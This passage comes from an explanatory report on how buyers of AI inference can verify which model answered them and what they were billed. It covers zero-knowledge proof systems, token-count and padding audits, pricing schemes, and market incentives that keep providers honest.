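For steps that are not sums, such as exponentials, the system uses a fixed table of valid inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. The proof works backwards from the answer through every layer to the prompt.

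The provider can derive the random numbers without the buyer by hashing everything it has written into the proof so far, so it cannot know t before it has fixed g. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, and it requires no live exchange with the buyer.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

These methods need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference involves rounding, so it has no single right answer to prove. Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model to integers first. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a shared scale. At a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.297.

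Proof systems also keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, which gives a provider another way to cheat. With a prime of 17, the number 35 leaves a remainder of 1, so a provider could write 5 × 7 = 1 and the equations would still hold. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that none of the quantities in the checked equations can grow large enough to wrap around it.

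Converting a model to integers changes its predictions. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions. The differences matter less in ordinary tests, where integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another, and that its developers ran no task benchmark.

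A proof therefore covers only the integer model, not the original model it was converted from. A host that advertises 16-bit weights but serves a provable integer version without telling the buyer is substituting one model for another, even though all its proofs are valid. If the host serves the 16-bit model but proves the integer one, some answers that the 16-bit model really produced will fail the check.

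Song, an independent researcher, regards this mismatch as a fundamental flaw. The mismatch can also leak secrets, because whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the model's hidden intermediate values. Someone who sends enough requests and notes which ones yield no proof can learn something about those values.

### How far the cost has fallen

Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The proof did not cover generating a reply. A later system, DeepProve, covers whole generated replies, but its reported speed was 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model with only 124 million weights. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

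Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier system to produce proofs for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its usual rate. Solberg tested Sable mainly on Qwen2.5-32B and proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds.

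| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 13 billion | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Weights used per token | 13 billion | about 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Chip | one NVIDIA A100 | one NVIDIA H100 | one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | 111 | 44 |
| Proof size | under 0.2 MB | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

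Newer chips account for part of the improvement, and better methods account for much of the rest. Older systems calculated with numbers about 256 bits wide, which graphics chips handle slowly, while recent ones use 31 to 64 bits. FlashProve also takes advantage of Maverick's mixture-of-experts design by doing work only for the roughly 17 billion weights that a token uses. It loads the model one piece at a time, so a single 80-gigabyte chip is enough.

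The system also proves tokens faster in batches, at 111 a second for 24 requests together and 17 for a single request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A batch of 24 takes almost four minutes and a single request about one, so buyers would usually get the proof some time after the answer.

Proving still takes a lot of computation because the provider has to commit to every intermediate value as well as to the weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's record contains about 600 billion numbers, almost 20 times the number of weights in the model. The provider has to encode and hash all of them.

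FlashProve takes an average of 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Solberg's integer model on the same tokens. These multiples have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. For a mixture-of-experts model, FlashProve needs 6 to 11 times less time per token and active weight than Sable.

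A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. At the listed rates for Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size, a host would charge between 0.2 and 1.3 cents for a request of that length, so the proof would cost at least about five times as much as the answer.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and the buyer needs neither a GPU nor the weights. Sable's proofs for the three models that Solberg tested take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core, but they are large, at 111 to 500 megabytes each. FlashProve's files are smaller, but a company that wanted a proof for each of a million requests would still have to download almost 19 terabytes, and checking the proofs would keep one processor core busy for about eight months.

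### How much of the reply each proof covers

A FlashProve proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. By default, it shows only that the last token is the one the committed model scores highest, given the tokens before it. An optional setting checks every token of the reply by a looser standard, which does not require each token to be the model's highest-scoring one.

FlashProve doesn't check sampling either. At ordinary temperatures, an honest server often picks a token other than the most likely one, and FlashProve cannot show that the server sampled fairly. A provider can also cut a reply short, because the truncated text passes as a complete reply.

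Sable covers these cases. Its proof includes every generated token, the rule for when to stop and the random draws. The buyer sends a random number with the request. This number, the prompt and the commitment together determine the seed, so the model can produce only one valid reply from the same inputs. The provider also can't write an answer with a small model and run the advertised model over it afterwards, a trick that defeats fingerprints of the computation.

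Solberg describes several ways around this guarantee. A provider could refuse requests until a buyer's random number gave a seed it liked, so buyers should count refusals. The integer model also has no defined output for some inputs, so even an honest provider cannot produce a proof for them. If the weights are open, the buyer can confirm this by rerunning the request.

Sable's more serious limitation is that it doesn't keep the model's weights secret. Every proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. Using Sable for a closed model would therefore in effect publish it. The buyer must also see the complete input, including any instructions the provider adds, because a proof with a hidden prompt fails the check. Sable therefore suits hosts of open-weight models. Their buyers can also have an auditor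 with a copy of the weights run cheaper statistical checks.

### FlashProve-Next and the cheating it tolerates

Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, avoids the conversion to integers. The provider serves the model as usual, with all its rounding, and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. It then proves that a random selection of blocks is correct to within the error that rounding could cause. The provider also commits to the hidden prompt and the sampling rule, while keeping both secret along with the weights.

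Because the system checks only a sample, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still pass at the default setting.

The number of checks follows from this threshold. If at least half of the computation is bad, a random check misses the bad part with a probability of at most one half, and 105 checks all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But the provider's own proof determines which blocks come up, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the proof until it gets a favourable selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

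2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or less than one in two trillion. FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks in each of three groups, 315 in all. Lowering the tolerated share from one half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving cost.

Song defends the loose default by pointing out that the usual ways of saving money affect most of the computation. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every block is wrong. Quantizing all the matrix products makes 68 to 100 percent of the computation wrong, depending on how the system counts it. To exploit the tolerance, a provider would have to keep two models running and switch between them within a reply, and would save less than half the cost.

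But Song also lists cheats that the system does not prevent, some of which would save a lot of computation. For example, a provider could blank out the earlier part of a conversation after the first few layers of the network. In an 80-layer model, this could save 92 percent of the work on that part, while only about 4 percent of the computation would count as bad. Song considers the trick exotic because nobody would do it except to fool this system, but dishonest providers would have a reason to try it if FlashProve-Next became common.

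The demonstrations so far are also small. The main proof of a full reply is for a model with 0.6 billion weights. It took 450 seconds of GPU time and is about 8 megabytes.

### Proving a random sample of replies

Few providers would pay 70 to 95 times as much to prove every reply, but they could prove some of them. With FlashProve, proving 1 percent of replies would add 70 to 95 percent to the ordinary inference bill. The increase may be smaller because, according to Song, those figures compare proving with prefill, a single pass over existing text. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is at least three times as fast as generation, so for long answers the increase could be a third as large or less.

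The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it would run the advertised model only for those. It therefore has to commit to all its replies before anyone chooses which ones to check. For example, it could publish a hash every evening that covers the day's requests and replies, and an unpredictable public lottery could then select some of them for proof. Buyers would also need to check that the hash includes the replies they received. Otherwise, the provider could commit to replies that the advertised model produced but that it never sent to anyone.

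A simpler method works if the buyer alone chooses which replies to check. The buyer already has the replies, so they can pick some at random and ask the provider to prove which model wrote them. If the provider signs each reply when sending it, it can't later deny having written any it can't produce a proof for.

Suppose a provider substitutes another model on a share r of replies, and the buyer demands proofs for k of them. If every substituted reply fails, the chance of catching the provider is

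1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With a substitution rate of r = 5 percent and k = 100 proofs, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. At a substitution rate of 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent with 100 proofs and 95 percent with 300.

The result depends on how many replies the provider proves and hardly at all on how many it sends. One hundred proofs cover 1 percent of 10,000 replies but only 0.01 percent of a million, where they add less than 1 percent to the inference bill. A single H100 can produce 100 FlashProve proofs in about 15 minutes, and the buyer can check them in 35 minutes on one processor thread. The same number of Sable proofs, each covering 4,096 tokens, would cost $6.40.

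In the worked example with *API-TAIL*, a loss of at least $345 was needed to deter a provider from substituting on 5 percent of requests. With 100 proofs, $101 would be enough.

The calculation assumes that a proof always exposes a substituted reply, but FlashProve checks only one token by default, and a cheaper model often picks the same token as the advertised one. If the two models agree 80 percent of the time, only one substituted reply in five fails the check. The chance that 100 proofs catch a provider substituting 5 percent of its replies then drops from 99 to 63 percent. A buyer should ask for a check of every token.

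An honest provider can also fail a check if it serves the 16-bit model at a temperature of zero but proves its replies with FlashProve's integer version. Their outputs differ at 6.8 to 9.4 percent of positions, so about that share of one-token checks would fail without any cheating. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the same integer model that it proves.

### Can the software be trusted?

A mathematical guarantee holds only if the software carries out the mathematics correctly. Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Constantin quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

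FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is fast and meant for daily use. The other is slow but written in Lean, which establishes that it accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports, and Anthropic acknowledges, that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

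No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. This is a greater risk for developers than for buyers. A buyer is safe from a faulty or dishonest prover as long as the checking program is sound. But a fault in the prover could leak information about the weights through the proofs, and a developer might not notice until someone had collected many of them.

FlashProve and Sable are open source, so outsiders can inspect them. The start-up Attestable reported in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Its proofs are only 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, Attestable had released nothing that outsiders could test and had not named its proof system. Buyers have little reason to rely on Attestable's proofs if nobody outside the company can examine the method.

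### Committed weights may not be the advertised ones

A proof shows that an answer was computed with the weights fixed by a cryptographic commitment. It doesn't show that those weights belong to the model named in the offer, so the buyer needs to know where the commitment came from.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run the published conversion program on it and calculate the commitment. Solberg insists that the server must never supply this value. The same applies to the tables and constants that the integer model uses, because a provider that chose its own tables could alter what the model computes without changing the weights.

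A reseller of a closed model can't produce a proof, but it could pass on the developer's proof. The buyer would then compare the commitment in the proof with the one on the developer's website. If the reseller had used a cheaper model, or shortened the conversation before forwarding it, the proof would not match what the buyer had ordered or sent. This would expose the worst substitutions researchers have found among resellers, but only if developers produced proofs.

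If buyers suspect the developer itself, they have no original model to compare against. A developer that committed to a cheap model on the first day could attach a valid proof to every reply. So someone has to test the committed model, as with attestation. An independent evaluator could demand a proof for each benchmark answer and publish the scores with the commitment. Buyers could then check for the same commitment in their own proofs.

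Proving 1,000 benchmark answers would be affordable, since it would take one H100 about two and a half hours if each answer fits into FlashProve's 1,024-token window. But reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens before they answer a hard question, and FlashProve cannot yet prove replies that long. Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens, but it would gradually reveal a closed model's weights.

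Test scores also measure a model's average performance. A model with excellent scores can still invent a citation, and the proof attached to that answer will be valid because the committed weights produced it.

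## Can buyers trust the token count they are billed for?

An API bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Buyers can look up the price, but the provider counts the tokens, so it can run the model it advertised and still bill too much. In credence-goods theory, reporting more tokens than the model produced is overcharging, and making the model produce more tokens than the task needed is overtreatment.

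### One text, several token counts

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the buyer would see the same word.

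Overreporting tokens also makes price lists misleading. A host that advertises $0.80 per million tokens and reports 25 percent too many earns as much per answer as an honest host that charges $1, and it wins the customers who compare prices.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose the probability of each token they report. Many servers use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A false split often contains a token from outside that group, which the disclosed probabilities would reveal. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every text. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. Using a simple program, the researchers could overcharge for answers from the small model Llama-3.2-1B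 by up to 11.2 percent at p = 0.99, 1.8 percent at 0.95 and 0.28 percent at 0.90. They used a temperature of 1.3, which suits creative writing better than most business tasks.

They recommend charging by the character instead, because buyers can count characters themselves. For a text to cost the same however the provider splits it, each token's price must be the sum of its characters' prices. The token "ascus", for example, must cost as much as its five letters, because each letter is also a token. If the average token has four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs 0.008 cents however it is split.

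If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, between 92 and 94 percent of answers remained profitable. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English. The researchers acknowledge that charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier.

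### Auditing the visible tokens

Anyone can download an open-weight model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and recount an answer. But models occasionally produce an unusual split themselves, so one mismatch proves little. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a test that combines many answers. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each text and subtracts this from the reported number. The excess E for answer i then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

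M(i) = M(i−1) × (1 + λ × E(i))

The weight λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20.

The score behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets on over-reporting. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the provider adds one token to every answer and λ is 0.05, the score grows by 5 percent with each answer and passes 20 at the 62nd. In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. The 5 percent limit on false alarms holds however many answers the auditor checks, whereas repeating an ordinary audit makes a false alarm more likely.

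The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each token. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute these for an open-weight model, but for a closed one the developer would have to give the auditor access.

### Billing errors and fraud

Lin and colleagues tested ten gateways and checked whether each one's bill matched its posted prices and reported token counts. For GPT-4o, eight bills matched, one was 7.6 percent too high and one was 62.8 percent too high. This check assumes the reported counts are accurate. One gateway whose bill matched had reported 365,097 output tokens, 82 percent more than OpenAI's own API used for the same questions. The gateway may have inflated the count, lengthened the answers or run another model.

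Even the 62.8 percent overcharge doesn't prove fraud, which requires intent. Billing systems also fail by accident. Sohail (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* that a South Korean developer received a $16.6 million bill from Anthropic in July 2026 while the account's dashboard showed $0.00. Anthropic blamed a billing system fault and said it had never taken the money, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report, *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026).

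That November, OpenAI mistakenly undercounted most subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 during launch week. It did not charge them for the difference, and it reset their usage limits once as an apology (The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026)).

Honest mistakes can overcharge or undercharge the customer, and a company can usually explain and correct them. Discrepancies that always favour the seller, or that return after a complaint, are more suspicious. They may also be too small for customers to notice, unlike a bill for $16.6 million.

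### Reasoning that buyers pay for but cannot read

A buyer needs the text to recount the tokens, and many developers hide their models' reasoning. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. They cite a benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

A provider could report more tokens than the model generated, or add meaningless text to the hidden reasoning and bill for it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit therefore has to establish, without access to the full reasoning, that the count is plausible and that the hidden tokens contributed to the answer.

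CoIn attempts this with the provider's help:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines the embeddings into one short commitment and gives this to a trusted auditor.
3. A buyer who doubts a bill selects some tokens at random. The provider reveals their embeddings, and the auditor checks them against the commitment. This makes it hard to bill for tokens that don't exist.
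4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block relates to the answer. If the result is unsatisfactory, the auditor opens more blocks, and flags the provider if none of them settles the matter.

CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of cases when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but only 40.1 percent when the provider forged 10 percent of the tokens. Genuine reasoning can also look suspicious, because models follow dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. The two networks judged it correctly only 83 and 88 percent of the time. Opening more blocks gives an honest provider further chances to pass, but a flag on a single answer is still weak evidence.

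The provider must also give up some secrecy. With blocks of 256 tokens, honest providers had to open an average of 38 percent of their blocks. A provider that CoIn wrongly flags may have to show the original text to clear itself.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the length of the hidden reasoning and comparing the estimate with the bill. Reasoning length can vary for the same question, so an estimate is better at exposing a doubled count than a 5 percent excess. Buyers can also roughly check the count against the response time. A model that generates 100 tokens a second cannot produce 10,000 reasoning tokens in ten seconds, although a dishonest provider could delay its answers to match the bill.

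*Token Inflation* (2026) points out that auditors of hidden tokens often depend on evidence that the provider supplies or influences. Such audits can discourage crude overcharging but can't guarantee a correct bill. Hardware attestation could provide better evidence. If someone had checked the server program, and the attested program counted the tokens and signed the total, buyers could trust the count without seeing the reasoning. A Sable proof would also confirm the count, but it is safe only for open-weight models.

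### Longer answers than the task needs

An accurate count doesn't rule out overtreatment. If a provider earns the same profit on every token, a longer answer always has a larger mark-up than a shorter one, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model predicts that the provider will supply the longer answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) shows that providers have a similar incentive to choose the amount of reasoning strategically.

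*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a provider could lengthen its visible answers. The researchers tried five methods, including a hidden instruction and extra training, on four open-weight models. Each method made answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of less than two percentage points. The largest increase was 720-fold, on multiple-choice questions. Because the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens, and providers could not lengthen a long report nearly as much.

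The audit relies on the fact that a padded answer is hard to lengthen further. The buyer sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. A question scores two points if the second answer is no longer than the first, one point if it is up to 60 percent longer, and zero otherwise. For example, an increase from 500 to 600 tokens scores one point, and an increase from 50 to 200 scores zero. The buyer asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the provider if the total is at least three.

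The audit detected padding 85 percent of the time on the four test models, averaged over providers that padded anywhere from none to all of their answers. It rarely flagged honest set-ups, but the false-alarm rate reached 7.3 percent for one model when it was given the harmless instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers then audited 15 third-party services that sold GPT models, and flagged seven. They don't treat this as proof of deliberate padding, and the flags may depend on the model instead. The audit flagged none of the four services selling GPT-4o-mini but six of the eight selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini. The newer models may respond less to a request for more detail, and the audit flags a service if this happens in as few as three of 20 answers. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own API would help show whether this explains the flags.

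Buyers can set a maximum length or a spending limit, which caps the loss but doesn't reveal whether a provider is padding its answers.

### Charging by the compressed kilobyte

In November 2026, Sarantinos proposed a commodity market in which buyers would pay for each kilobyte of output after compression with zstd, a free program that shortens files by removing repetition. They would pay nothing extra for input or reasoning. Anyone could check the bill by compressing the answer with the same version of zstd, and a provider would gain nothing by misreporting how the text splits into tokens or how many tokens the model used for reasoning.

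The compression-based meter works well against repetition. If a 2,000-byte answer compresses to 1,000 bytes, repeating the whole answer adds only a few bytes to the compressed file, but 2,000 bytes of new explanation could add nearly another 1,000. Sarantinos replies that relevant filler compresses, which is doubtful because a new example or caveat can be relevant without repeating anything. Sarantinos also argues that buyers will notice irrelevant filler. This is too optimistic, since a language model judge in experiments by Chen and colleagues rated 97 percent of the answers lengthened by a hidden instruction as natural.

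A provider could also raise the temperature slightly, which makes text less predictable and therefore harder to compress. Sarantinos expects buyers to notice this too, but Karvonen and colleagues found that even an auditor who has the weights can miss a small change in temperature.

Charging by the compressed size of the answer is harder when the prompt is long and the answer is short. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates, a request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. If the answer compresses to about one kilobyte, an equivalent price would be 2.8 cents per kilobyte. When a law firm submits a 100,000-token contract and asks whether it contains a certain clause, the input alone costs 80 cents at token rates. At the per-kilobyte price, a one-word answer of perhaps 20 compressed bytes would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

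Sarantinos acknowledges the problem and expects caching and shorter prompts to reduce it. Providers would cover the remaining cost by charging everyone a higher average rate, as an insurer does. However, that rate may be too low if other sellers still charge by the token. Customers with long documents would switch to per-kilobyte pricing, while those with short prompts and long answers would leave for cheaper per-token pricing. The average cost per kilobyte would then rise, and providers would have to raise the price. The single price in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model has the same weakness when buyers can shop around.

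Free reasoning also reverses the provider's incentive. Under token billing, the provider can earn more by making the model think longer, but under the compressed meter every reasoning token is a cost, so it gains by cutting the reasoning short and the buyer risks undertreatment. Sarantinos leaves this problem to a separate institution that would grade quality. That institution would have to detect skimped reasoning, substituted models and well-written padding, none of which the meter can measure.

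*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform where providers bid for each query. The platform learns from graded answers which providers meet the buyer's quality threshold. Once it has enough data, the cheapest qualified provider wins and receives roughly the second-lowest bid. If two qualified providers have average costs of 1 and 4 cents per query, the first gets the work for about 4 cents, however many tokens it uses.

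A provider on this platform gains nothing by padding an answer, and it loses the work if it skimps so much that its average quality falls below the threshold. But the platform needs many similar queries and a reliable way to grade the answers, such as automated tests for code. Buyers may also pay more than they do now if one provider is much cheaper to run than its rivals, because the second-lowest bid will be far above the winner's costs.

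## Do reputation, competition and certification keep providers honest?

Few buyers audit their providers and even fewer receive proofs, so a provider's honesty depends largely on whether it would lose customers by cheating. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, argues that a firm keeps its promises if the profit it expects from future honest sales exceeds what it could gain by cheating now. This requires a price above cost, because otherwise the firm would have no future profit to lose.

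### How much a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers discover poor quality after the purchase and tell one another. Buyers of inference often don't discover it, so the lost profit has to be multiplied by the chance of detection, as in the earlier condition for cheating. Honesty pays if

g < q × F,

where g is the provider's gain from a month of cheating, q is the chance that its customers notice that month and leave, and F is the value of the honest profit it would otherwise have earned from them later.

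Suppose a host handles a million requests a month and earns 0.05 cents on each, or $500 a month. F then depends on how long its customers would stay if it were honest. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks consumer subscriptions through the receipts of a US panel. Among people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4 percent still subscribed to ChatGPT six months later, a loss of about 3.6 percent a month. Among people who paid for both, 72.5 percent kept ChatGPT, a loss of about 5.2 percent a month. API customers may behave differently, but F would be about $13,500 at the first rate and $9,100 at the second.

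If a cheaper model saves the host $2,000 a month, honesty pays when customers have at least a 15 percent chance per month of noticing, or 22 percent for the less loyal customers. One good audit a month would be enough if customers shared the result. But if the chance is 2 percent, even a host with loyal customers would need to earn 0.37 cents on every request to have a reason to stay honest, which is more than the 0.33 cents that the sample request to DeepSeek V4 Pro cost in total.

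In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, where buyers could not warn one another, reputation did not reduce undertreatment.

A large developer risks its business with all its customers, and they can leave quickly. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that in early 2026 Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US ranking of free apps and Anthropic said its paid subscribers had more than doubled. Built In links the move to concerns about governance and data portability. Users can read about those issues, but they would learn of a secret change of model only if someone detected it or an employee disclosed it. So for developers, F is large but q may be very small.

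An anonymous reseller has little to lose from getting caught because it can reopen under a new name. If reopening takes a month, getting caught costs it $500 in lost profit plus the price of a new website. Cheating for $2,000 a month would be profitable even if customers noticed every time.

A marketplace can make it harder for a host to shed a bad reputation by changing its name. When OpenRouter sorts by quality, it ranks well-established hosts above those with little data, so a host that returned under a new name would start with less traffic. This ranking doesn't affect unofficial resellers, which find their customers elsewhere.

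### Competition when the buyer can score the answers

*Pay for The Second-Best Service* proves that even a buyer who can score every answer can't be sure of much more than the second-best provider's honest service. It models delegation as a game and shows how the buyer can get close to that limit. The buyer announces in advance how they will divide their queries among several providers, each with a public price per token. The provider that gets a query secretly decides how much to spend on each token and how many tokens to report. The buyer pays the price times the reported number of tokens, then scores the answer in money. The buyer's gain is the score minus the payment.

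*Pay for The Second-Best Service* defines an honest provider as one that spends its whole price on running the model. Honest profit is therefore zero, and providers can earn money only by cheating. The buyer can't eliminate cheating under this assumption, but can limit it with a procedure in four phases:

1. The buyer sends every provider the same number of trial queries and calculates the average gain from each.
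2. The buyer tells the best provider what the runner-up's average was, and gives it most of the remaining queries for as long as its own average stays close to that level or above it.
3. If the best provider manages this to the end, it gets a batch of queries that the buyer doesn't check. The other providers get a batch too.
4. Every provider gets more unchecked queries, and the number rises with the gain it gave the buyer in the trial.

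On an unchecked query, a provider spends nothing and bills for the longest possible answer. The buyer sets the number of queries in the last phase so that each extra cent the buyer gains in the trial earns the provider two cents in the last phase. A provider that pads a trial answer by one token therefore earns the price of one token but later loses the price of two. Using a weaker model in the trial to save money is also unprofitable if better models add more to the value of the answers than to their cost.

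Each provider then has a strategy that is close to its best whatever the others do, and the buyer gets nearly what the second-best provider would give if it were honest. Suppose that, if honest, the best provider could give the buyer a gain of 10 cents per query and the second-best could give 7. The buyer gets about 7 cents, and the best provider keeps the difference by running a cheaper model or inflating the bill. The average shortfall below 7 cents per query shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

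A simulation tested the method with a million queries and three providers, each able to choose among three models. At those settings, the trial takes about 4,000 queries per provider. If every provider gave the buyer a gain in the trial, the unchecked phases take at least 16,000 queries per provider, so the buyer has to count about 5 percent of all queries as lost.

The buyer never needs to know which model ran, but must be able to put a value on every answer. The simulation used a task about the maximum flow through a network, for which a program can compute the right answer, but a buyer of legal advice has no such program. The proof also assumes that providers don't collude. A runner-up could deliberately do badly in the trial to lower the standard for the winner, in return for a share of the winner's savings.

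### Competition on price

When buyers compare prices but don't measure quality, competition favours hosts that secretly cut costs. The auction by Rontogiannis and colleagues uses a quality threshold to avoid this.

OpenRouter's records show how much quality buyers can lose when hosts are ranked by price. They cover tool calls, in which a model calls a function in the buyer's program, such as a web search, and supplies the inputs in a fixed format. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that OpenRouter used to favour cheaper hosts when it chose where to send a request. In March 2026 it began to rank hosts by quality as well as price for requests that involve tools. The share of faulty tool calls then fell by 88 percent for the open-weight model GLM-5 and by 80 percent for GLM-4.7, from about 8 percent of calls to about 1 percent. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it fell from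 5.6 to 3.5 percent.

The hosts that made more errors weren't necessarily cheating. Oliva found no measurable effect of quantization on tool calls and mostly blames the software that converts a model's text into calls. Buyers still received worse service, and the price-based ranking had favored the hosts that provided it.

### Developers test the hosts of their models

The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to care how others run it, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began publishing tests of individual hosts in 2025. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API.

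The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made, and the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, Moonshot's API scored only about 84 percent when the company compared it with itself, so the company set the pass mark for one model, Kimi K2-0905, at 80 percent. The second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format. In November 2025, some of the results for that model were:

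| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together AI | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

The two measures detect different faults. Groq formatted every tool call correctly but often differed from Moonshot's API on which requests needed one. Together AI passed on that measure, but more than a quarter of its calls were faulty.

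The test led to repairs in vLLM, the serving program that many hosts use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt that produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. The program had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, inserted stray code where an earlier message was empty, and discarded calls whose labels were in a slightly different format. Some of the repairs were to files that Moonshot had published with the model. After the repairs, the same test produced about 1,000 valid calls. A buyer who had seen only the first result might have suspected the host of serving a much weaker model.

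About a quarter of the calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that the buyer had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with an extra program called an "Enforcer", which is not part of the published weights. A host can therefore run the right weights and still fail the developer's test.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader successor test suite along with its K2.6 model. The suite first checks that the host enforces the correct sampling settings, because Moonshot had traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong ones. It then tests image reading, reasoning about images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, long answers reveal quantization damage and memory faults that short tests miss. The suite takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives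 hosts early access to models so that they can fix problems before release, and has promised a public leaderboard.

### Marketplaces and independent testers

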